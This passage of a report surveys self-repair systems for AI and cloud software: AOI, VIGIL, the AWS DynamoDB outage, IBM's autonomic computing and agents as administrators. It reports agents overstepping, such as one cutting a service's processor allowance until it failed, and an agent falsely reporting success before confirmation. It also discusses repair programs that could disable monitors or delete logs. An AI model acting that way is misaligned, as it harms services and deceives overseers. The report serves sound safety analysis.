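4. When the Observer has enough evidence, it sends a repair instruction to the Executor. The Executor can change the system, but only with commands on an approved list, and it can ask the Probe for a last check first.

The permissions limit the damage from a wrong hypothesis, since an agent that can only read cannot delete a database while looking for the fault. But an approved list only controls which commands the Executor may use. If the list permits restarts, the Executor can still restart a healthy service. The Observer also depends entirely on the Compressor's summaries, so the diagnosis may miss details that the Compressor drops.

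Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks in which faults affect three applications running on live server clusters. They compared it with the benchmark's basic agent and with STRATUS, an earlier system of cooperating agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved. The rows for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, are averages over five runs, and the other rows come from single runs.

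| Model and system | Detect (32 tasks) | Locate (28) | Find the cause (13) | Repair (13) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, basic agent | 25 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 78 | 25 | 15 | 23 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 91 | 32 | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B, STRATUS | 41 | 11 | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B, AOI | 67 | 28 | 8 | 23 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic agent | 69 | 54 | 15 | 77 | 57 |

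AOI did better than STRATUS in every category when both used the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to separating reading from writing, which lets the agents explore without damaging anything, whereas STRATUS sometimes made matters worse by attempting repairs too early. This is plausible, but AOI also has its own memory and compression, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

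The paper's headline result for Qwen3-14B is higher, at 66.3%, because it counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded. That measure can suit diagnosis, where an engineer can check five suggestions, but it is misleading for repair, since a wrong repair may change the live system before the next attempt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 10 of 13 faults but found the cause in only 2 of 13 diagnosis tasks. Yang and colleagues think the model recognises standard remedies, such as restarting a program or undoing an update. These remedies often work in cloud software, but both would fail in the pharmacy case.

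Better diagnosis also did not improve repair in AOI. After the Observer was trained further on 23 tasks, AOI solved 42.9% of 63 other tasks, up from 33.7%. Detection rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but locating faults became slightly less accurate. Repair stayed at 14.3% because the Executor, which writes the repair commands, did not receive the further training. Three of the 37 tasks that Claude had failed were repairs, and no version of AOI completed any of them.

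AOI failed on 29 of the 86 tasks in every configuration. Yang and colleagues point out that these failures are predictable, so operators could send such incidents straight to a person. All the tests involved faults in ordinary cloud software, and none required repairing an AI model or its prompt.

### VIGIL: proposed changes to prompts and code

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that maintains another agent without taking part in its tasks. The program, also called VIGIL, runs in stages when someone starts it, usually on the last 12 to 24 hours of the agent's log.

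1. Fixed rules give each event a label and a strength. A delay, for instance, receives the label "anxiety". The labels have emotional names, but they are ordinary scores.
2. VIGIL stores the scores and gives older ones less weight. A score's strength halves every 12 hours by default.
3. It sorts the results into "roses" (successes), "buds" (possible improvements) and "thorns" (failures).
4. It writes a new version of one section of the agent's prompt. If the section that defines the agent's core identity differs by a single byte, it abandons the change.
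5. It proposes changes to the agent's code, which developers can review and install.

VIGIL does not repair a running agent. Cruz presents live repair as a straightforward extension, but it would remove the pause in which a person can reject a bad proposal.

The test used Robin-A, an artificial agent built for the test to set reminders. In all 12 events in its log, Robin-A sent the user a success message before the service behind it had confirmed that the reminder was set. Confirmation took 97 seconds on average. VIGIL proposed waiting for the confirmation, retrying failed calls and writing all times in one time zone. After these changes, Robin-A sent no early success messages and the average delay was 8 seconds.

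The new code waits for confirmation, which explains the drop from 12 early messages to none. The shorter delay is harder to interpret, because waiting for a service does not make it faster and Cruz doesn't test the changes separately. The figure of 97 seconds may also be wrong, since the old log mixed local and universal time, which Cruz says made delays calculated from it unreliable.

VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed during the test because one function passed the same setting to another function twice. VIGIL reported the exact error, suggested two corrections and produced a provisional diagnosis from stored scores. Someone then corrected the code by hand, and the tool worked on the next run.

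Cruz calls this self-repair and writes that it needed no outside intervention, which contradicts the paper's own account of the manual correction. VIGIL produced a good error report, but a person made the repair. The fault was also an easy one, because the programming language had already identified the function and setting responsible.

VIGIL would probably miss the failed drug order, even though Robin-A's mistake was very similar. VIGIL runs separately from the agent but gets all its information about events from the agent's log. Robin-A's log recorded when each confirmation arrived, whereas the hospital agent's log contains only "status: ok", which VIGIL's rules would score as a success.

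Cruz revised *VIGIL* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The new version focuses on problems visible only across many sessions, such as slowly growing delays. In a test with 20 agents over seven rounds, VIGIL was the only one of four systems to detect new types of failure, which it did in the fourth round. None of the four raised a false alarm. Results were the same in three repetitions with different random settings. This suggests that VIGIL is consistent but adds little evidence that it would work elsewhere, because fixed rules tend to give the same results each time.

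The revision also uses records from 100 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent. All 100 of VIGIL's proposed changes were valid Python and ran without errors, and Claude, as judge, rated their correctness at an average of 4.20 out of 5. This evaluation is much broader than the 12-event case, but a change can run without errors and still leave the fault in place. To test a repair, someone has to reproduce the failure, apply the change and check that the failure is gone.

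### Amazon's outage in October 2025

Automatic repair can also cause a failure. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains how this happened there on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

Amazon had automated the upkeep of these addresses. A program called the Planner checked the health and capacity of the servers that distribute traffic, and wrote plans for where to send it. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in different locations and carried out the plans. The Planner and the Enactors correspond to the planning and execution stages of the MAPE-K loop.

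1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main DynamoDB address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The other Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
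5. The main address had no servers left, and the resulting inconsistency prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

New connections began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes. The automation could not repair the damage, so they restored the address information by hand, finishing by 2:25 am.

Each component worked as designed. Running three independent Enactors protected Amazon against the loss of one, but it also made this collision possible. If the Enactor had compared the plans again and made the replacement in one uninterruptible step, it would have kept the newer plan. A rule against deleting a plan in use would also have prevented the empty address.

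A hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a repair program queues a job at 9:00 to restore yesterday's version of the connecting software. At 9:20, an engineer corrects the field name. If the program runs the job at 9:30 without checking the software again, it will undo the correction.

When the database recovered, a system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them and tried to register those again all at once. The registrations expired before it could finish, so it kept queuing new attempts and made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. Restarting worked because the fault was in the queued work, which a restart erases.

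### Oscillation and cooling-off periods

A repair loop oscillates when it repeatedly applies a repair and then reverses it, as happened later in the same outage. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, received new servers before those servers' network settings were ready. Health checks on the new servers alternately failed and succeeded, and the automation removed servers after each failure and returned them after each success.

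The extra work overloaded the health-check system, and delayed checks made the automation take even more capacity out of service, including working servers. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic removal. They switched it back on at 2:09 pm, after the underlying problem was over.

Operators can reduce oscillation by using separate thresholds for starting and ending a repair. The hospital might switch to phone orders when more than 20% of the agent's orders fail, but return to the agent only when fewer than 5% fail. With a single threshold of 20%, small changes in a failure rate near 20% could switch the ward back and forth repeatedly. The agent places no real orders while it is out of use, so the hospital needs test orders to check whether it has recovered.

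Hobbs and colleagues describe a related method called latching, in which the backup stays in control until the system meets a release condition. The F-16 system releases control when the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground. Other designs require a person to reset them.

A cooling-off period prevents further repairs until the last one has had time to work. If a rollback needs ten minutes to take effect and the monitor checks every minute, an automatic repair loop without this pause could trigger nine more rollbacks and end up ten versions back. The pause should be longer than a repair normally takes to work, but a long pause delays the next attempt when the first repair was wrong.

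Retries need limits for a similar reason. If the agent, the connecting software and the gateway each try a failing call three times, one order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests when the pharmacy's service is already having trouble. Usually only one of these components should retry, waiting longer after each failure.

### Limits on the scope of a repair

After the outage, Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit is useful even if nobody knows why the checks are failing, because a fault in the checker may cause many sudden failures.

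A hospital with 40 agents could allow a repair program to change at most four at a time, wait ten minutes after each group and continue only if the results are good. If the repair is harmful, the other 36 agents keep working. If it is correct, the last group receives it 90 minutes after the first, which may be too slow for a dangerous fault. The hospital could set a higher limit for suspending agents than for changing their code, provided the staff can handle the extra phone orders.

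The program that carries out repairs should also have limited permissions. It should not be able to change the monitor, delete logs or raise its own limits, since a mistaken repair could otherwise remove the evidence of its failure.

### Human approval and authorised medical devices

Human approval is useful only if there is time for it. In the Arizona dive, the instructor called three times for the student to recover, and the aircraft had to act by itself. A drug order usually leaves minutes for a decision. The hospital could let software suspend the agent or retry a failed connection, but require human approval before it clears memory or changes prompts, models or code. The approver should see the pharmacy's record and the test results, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong repair.

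Approval by the hospital's staff may not be enough if the AI system is an authorised medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes specific future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

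Such a plan could cover retraining a model on new scans within fixed accuracy limits. Writing one for a program like VIGIL would be much harder, because VIGIL composes new prompts and code in response to whatever it finds. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the original conformity assessment.

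If the ward's ordering agent counts as a medical device, the hospital could immediately suspend it and phone in orders, because this would normally leave the authorised product unchanged. The manufacturer would have to decide whether the corrected connecting software needs a new review.

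## What carries over from autonomic fault management

Engineers developed restarts, rollbacks and fallbacks to manage ordinary servers and networks, where they have spent about 25 years trying to automate every step from alarm to repair. Their designs rely on assumptions about how faults behave that do not always hold for AI models.

### IBM's blueprint

IBM launched its autonomic computing programme in 2001 because it expected computer systems to become too complex for even skilled administrators to manage. Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft began similar programmes. In a 2003 paper, Kephart and Chess described systems that would pursue goals set by administrators. These systems would configure themselves, tune their own performance, repair their own faults and defend themselves against attack.

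In an April 2003 press release, IBM (2003) announced a royalty-free blueprint that other companies could use to build such systems. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, by White, Hanson and colleagues at IBM, describes the interfaces each component needs and how components connect to each other. The researchers tried many of these ideas in two prototypes.

Besides the sensors and effectors on each managed element, a manager needs a store of known symptoms, which are patterns of events that point to a particular problem. Lecture slides from IBM (2004) show how an event leads to a repair. For a database running out of disk space, the process would look like this.

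1. The database reports slow writes, and the storage system reports that its disk is 95% full. Both use IBM's Common Base Event format.
2. The monitor stage combines the two events into one known symptom, "storage nearly full".
3. The analyse stage chooses an action, which is to free some space.
4. The plan stage works out the steps, such as deleting temporary files and then adding a disk.
5. The execute stage carries out the steps through the effectors.

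The symptom store lets every manager reuse a diagnosis one engineer has made, but it can't help with a problem nobody has seen before.

One manager can also manage another. Another set of slides from IBM (2004) describes an "orchestrating" manager that turns a business goal, such as processing every sale within two seconds, into goals for particular resources. A "touchpoint" manager receives one of these goals and selects the effectors to use. Each manager has its own sensors and effectors, which let the manager above observe and adjust it. A higher manager can therefore detect when two lower ones are making incompatible repairs.

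The blueprint puts the manager outside the managed element but leaves the sensors on the element, so a false entry in the element's log would still mislead the manager.

### Telecom networks and the GANA model

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, developed these ideas for networks in its Generic Autonomic Network Architecture (GANA), which places control loops at four levels.

| Level | What the loop controls | Example |
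|---|---|---|
| Protocol | One communication protocol | A routing protocol adjusts its own timers |
| Function | A group of related protocols in a device | A router coordinates its routing protocols |
| Node | A whole device | A router handles its own faults and security |
| Network | Many devices | An operator's system changes routes across a region |

The network-level loops belong to what ETSI calls the Knowledge Plane, which also contains a shared information store and a service that translates between vendors' data formats.

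The lower loops are fast but use only local information, while the upper ones are slower and can compare many devices. If a cable breaks, a router can switch to a backup path in a fraction of a second without diagnosing why the link failed. The network level can then compare reports from several routers and find the cable they share.

The hospital could divide its fault handling the same way, with the connecting software retrying failed requests and an outside diagnoser comparing results across wards. But network engineers have published protocols that specify how a router should respond to a message, and the hospital has no equivalent for how a model should respond to a request in ordinary English.

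### How much of this came into use

When the blueprint appeared, IT World Canada reported that IBM's DB2 database and WebSphere application server already had load-balancing and self-healing features. IBM defined five levels of automation, from manual management at level 1 to automation guided by business goals at level 5. In Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004), IBM's Ric Telford says that customers could already reach levels 4 and 5 in parts of their systems. His example is a product that measured transaction times and allocated more servers when performance fell. This was a vendor's claim about its own products, and adding servers requires very little diagnosis.

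The best evidence on later adoption comes from a survey that Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues ran between late 2020 and mid-2022 and reported in *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022). They invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries. Of the 184 who replied, 100 (54%) had worked with a system that monitors and adapts itself. Weyns and colleagues conclude that industry uses such systems widely. However, they recruited participants through their own professional networks, so 54% is probably too high an estimate for the whole industry.

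The participants mostly described simple adaptation. Among 101 examples, 33 were auto-scaling, which adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes, and 28 were auto-tuning, which adjusts settings. Another 22 participants described only monitoring and analysis, possibly with a person making the changes. When asked about benefits, participants mentioned lower costs 25 times and robustness 21 times. One gave the example of a new server starting automatically when another fails.

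Industry therefore seems to have adopted the loop mainly for jobs where the right response is the same whatever the cause. A dead server needs replacing whether its disk or its power supply failed. Finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault has been much harder to automate, so researchers have tried adding language models to the loop.

### Language models that manage computers

People use "self-healing AI" to describe both a language model that repairs ordinary servers in place of an administrator and software that manages a system containing a language model and tries to repair that system. Success at repairing servers is not evidence that anyone can repair a model.

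Researchers from Microsoft and Nanjing University tested language models as administrators in a 2024 paper that borrows Kephart and Chess's title, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, and asks whether such models can make that vision a reality. They used Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of small services, and gave each service its own agent running GPT-4 Turbo. A planner wrote commands, an executor ran them, and the planner used the results to decide what to do next. A group manager, also a language model, could divide larger jobs among the agents.

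The researchers then replaced a service with a broken copy, used up its processor capacity, or steadily increased its traffic. They ran each test three times. In each run, an agent working alone had up to three attempts to notice the problem, find the cause and repair it.

| Task | One agent alone | With a group manager |
|---|---|---|
| Judge correctly whether the service met its targets | 20 of 27 | 9 of 10 |
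| Find the cause | 6 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Repair the problem | 3 of 12 | 8 of 19 |

The numbers of attempts differ because some problems had already gone away and some agents never looked for a cause. In two of the three runs with a broken service, the group manager repaired it without finding the right cause. Claude similarly repaired far more faults than it explained in the AOI tests described earlier.

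Some attempts also caused damage. An agent asked to reduce processor use cut the service's processor allowance so far that the service stopped working. These results show why detection, diagnosis and repair should be scored separately. They are small-scale and come from an old model, so they don't establish what current models can do.

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues), a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared two ways of using a model. In one design, the model handled only the analyse and plan stages, and ordinary code did the rest. In the other, the model replaced the whole loop and decided when to use its tools for reading the system's state and history and for making changes.

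Both designs were tested on a wireless sensor network, where the manager had to save energy without losing too much data, and on a simulated network infected with malware. In the malware test, cutting connections slowed the infection but left the network less connected. Rules written by experts served as a baseline. The models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and each setup ran ten times.

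| Manager | Typical time per decision | Invalid actions, sensor network | Invalid actions, malware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 2 milliseconds | 0% | 0% |
| Model inside the loop | 1 to 9 seconds | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Model replacing the loop | 11 to 45 seconds | 10.6% | 90.0% |

The times cover all the models, and the percentages are for Qwen 3.5, which made the fewest invalid proposals on the sensor network in both designs. Most invalid actions broke a simple limit, such as a transmitter's maximum power. They did no damage because ordinary code checked every action before carrying it out.

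When Qwen replaced the loop, the sensor network lost 6.5% of its data packets, compared with 11.4% under the expert rules, but used about 12% more energy. In the malware test, about 90% of machines stayed healthy, compared with 81% under the expert rules, but the network kept fewer of its connections. The model's trade-offs differed from those of the expert rules and may or may not be better. Kara and colleagues recommend keeping expert rules where they exist and using a model where nobody has written any.

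### Software that manages AI systems

The computers that train AI models already have automatic fault management. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies 72,550 repair tickets that one such platform accumulated over four years. Three of the paper's four authors work at Meta. Firmware, which is software built into the hardware, reads the sensors, and management software diagnoses faults. An orchestration layer takes machines out of service and returns them after repair, and no language model makes the repairs.

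Of the tickets, 49% involved more than one layer. Tickets involving only one layer took 5.5 days to resolve on average, while the 528 involving all four, including the hardware, took 36.5 days. Yet the 233 tests that engineers ran before releasing the platform checked each layer separately and covered only 7 of the 34 paths along which faults appeared to spread.

Kulkarni and colleagues propose choosing tests that cross layers and cover as many new paths as possible. In simulations, 9 to 12 such tests covered every path on each of three platforms. Choosing cross-layer tests at random worked almost as well. On one platform, a typical random run needed 14 tests instead of 12. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using tests that cross layers.

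The map of paths is less certain than these results suggest. On the platform with the tickets, a path means that two parts often appear in the same ticket, which doesn't prove that a fault in one affected the other. The paper also reports 80,493 tickets for one path, which is more than the total number of tickets, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The four tests on real hardware are more informative.

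| Fault introduced | Response |
|---|---|
| Network errors too infrequent for the firmware to log | A separate health check found them |
| A circuit-board fault that made sensors disappear | No alarm |
| A coolant leak and an overheating processor, reported together | Two unconnected repair recommendations |
| A false report of a critical temperature | The management software accepted it |

If the leak had caused the overheating, the system might have ordered two repairs for one fault. IBM's orchestrating managers could help prevent this, but only if they had information linking the cooling system to the processor.

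Other researchers have applied control loops to AI systems themselves. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules for emergencies and language models for slower planning. A separate verifier checks each plan against fixed limits, such as a maximum number of servers. One of the test systems, SWITCH, changes between AI models as it runs. There, POLARIS reduced the typical response time by 27.3% and disruptive model changes by 87.1%, compared with an existing method. These figures measure the speed and stability of the service, not whether the AI's answers were correct.

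Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, put a MAPE-K loop inside every agent in a group, so that agents monitor each other. Each agent collects signals that another is behaving safely (S), behaving oddly (D) or showing signs of a known attack (P). If all signals have equal weight, the danger score is

k = (D + P − S) / (D + P + S).

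For example, if S = 8, D = 1 and P = 1, the score is −0.6, which counts as safe and raises trust in that agent. Agents also share their trust ratings, so the group can isolate one that has behaved badly.

With GPT-4o, the group scored 88.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 82.6 for the best of four other designs. But a task score doesn't show whether the loop blamed the right agent. The ordering agent's false message would probably count as a safe signal, because it was polite, prompt and similar to every true message. If the agents then shared their ratings, the whole group would trust the ordering agent more.

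### Five borrowed assumptions

Darabi and colleagues argue that ordinary software fails predictably, while agents fail in ways that depend on context. That is partly true, but an AI system also contains a lot of ordinary software. The table roughly assesses five assumptions behind autonomic fault management. Serving software loads a model and runs users' requests through it.

| Assumption | Hardware | Serving software | Tool connections | Learned behaviour |
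|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify normal behaviour | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only for narrow tasks |
| Faults lie in identifiable components | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely |
| The same input reproduces the fault | Often | Often | Usually | Only some of the time |
| Sensors report accurately | Mostly | Mostly | If records come from both sides | No sensor measures truth |
| A known repair exists | Usually | Usually | Usually | Rarely |

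### Engineers can specify normal behaviour

A few numerical limits are very useful for monitoring servers. The Sock Shop test required every service to be ready, to use less than half of its processor and memory allowance, and to answer 99% of requests within about 200 milliseconds. An operator can set similar limits for the servers that run an AI model. Tool connections can have exact rules too, such as the hospital's 60-second deadline for a pharmacy receipt.

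Limits like these don't work for checking the meaning of the agent's output. If the ward asks the agent to summarise a patient's notes, hundreds of different summaries would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all in advance. A summary that reads well could also leave out a serious allergy.

Designers can instead specify the parts that matter most. If the patient's record lists allergies in a separate field, a program can check that each one appears in the summary. Experts can check the rest by grading a sample of summaries. If a pharmacist reads 100 summaries a week and finds three with serious mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A weekly sample of this size would reveal a sharp decline in quality but not a small one.

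### Faults lie in identifiable components

A manager can replace a broken processor or correct an outdated field name because each fault has a location. The repair tickets show that finding the location can be hard even in hardware, but engineers usually find a part to fix. The studies of agent software described earlier also found many faults in the code between components, where the assumption that each fault has a location works well.

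Tracing a failure to a faulty component works badly for learned behaviour. Suppose a doctor writes "hold the warfarin", meaning that the patient should not receive this blood thinner, and the agent asks the pharmacy to keep a dose in reserve. The software runs correctly, and the model has used a common meaning of "hold". A prompt that defines the word would prevent the mistake, and so might a different model or a form with a "do not give" box, so it is unclear whether the prompt, the model or the form is the faulty component. Inside the model, the misreading comes from calculations involving billions of numbers, and the model also uses most of those numbers to interpret other requests.

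Engineers can still replay the request, changing the model, prompt, tool or stored memory one at a time, to find a change that prevents the failure. That is often all the hospital needs, even if nobody can say exactly where the fault was.

### The same input reproduces the fault

The pharmacy rejects the old field name every time, so an engineer can reproduce that fault with a single request. A model usually picks its words partly at random and may misread a request only occasionally. Turning off the randomness helps, but answers can still differ because a server may process requests in different groups and round its calculations differently.

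If the model fails on a fraction q of runs, an engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

runs. For a failure that occurs 2% of the time, this is 149 runs. Checking a repair is just as slow. If the engineer changes the prompt and sees no failures in 50 runs, the failure rate could still be almost 6%, so the change may have done nothing.

Designers therefore save the exact input, the model version, the settings and the tools' replies, and compare failure rates over many runs.

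Using a language model as the manager can introduce the same problem to systems that did not have it. In the Microsoft study, an agent working alone repaired the broken service in two of three runs. An operator who had seen only one of the successful runs might have trusted the agent too much.

### Sensors report accurately

IBM's manager could usually treat "disk 95% full" as a fact. The hardware tests by Kulkarni and colleagues show that even this trust needs limits, since the management software accepted a false temperature and did not detect that other sensors had vanished. A monitor can catch missing sensors by keeping a list of those that should be present and treating any absence as a fault. The hospital could similarly check that there is one gateway record for every order the agent reports.

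No instrument measures whether a model's sentence is true. Designers can check the sentence against a record from outside the agent, if one exists. Otherwise, they can use a model-based judge and measure its error rate on examples with known answers. If a hospital tests a judge on 50 notes that pharmacists deliberately made misleading and it misses 15, engineers know that a note the judge doesn't flag may still be misleading.

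### A known repair exists

IBM's symptom store works because many server faults recur and have standard remedies. Engineers can replace a failed processor, restart a stuck program or update a field name, then test whether the fault is gone. Even for faults like these, automatic repair can spread the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30% of cascading failures.

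Engineers have no standard fix for a model that misreads a request. They can rewrite the prompt, add examples or train the model further, but each change can also affect requests the model used to handle correctly. Suppose the agent misreads 10 of every 1,000 requests. A new prompt corrects eight of these but causes mistakes in 1.5% of the other 990, or about 15 requests. The agent now misreads about 17 requests per 1,000. Engineers who tested only the original ten would conclude that the repair had worked.

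Limiting the harm first is usually safer. The hospital could send every request containing "hold" to a pharmacist while engineers test a new prompt on a large set of old requests. If no prompt works well enough, the hospital could permanently require staff to use a form to stop a drug.

The symptom store is still useful, but as a collection of tests. Each time engineers diagnose a failure, they can save the request, the relevant records and a description of an acceptable result. They can run the whole collection many times before changing the model, the prompt or a tool. This can reveal when an old misreading has come back, though a manager can't use the store to find out how to repair the next one.
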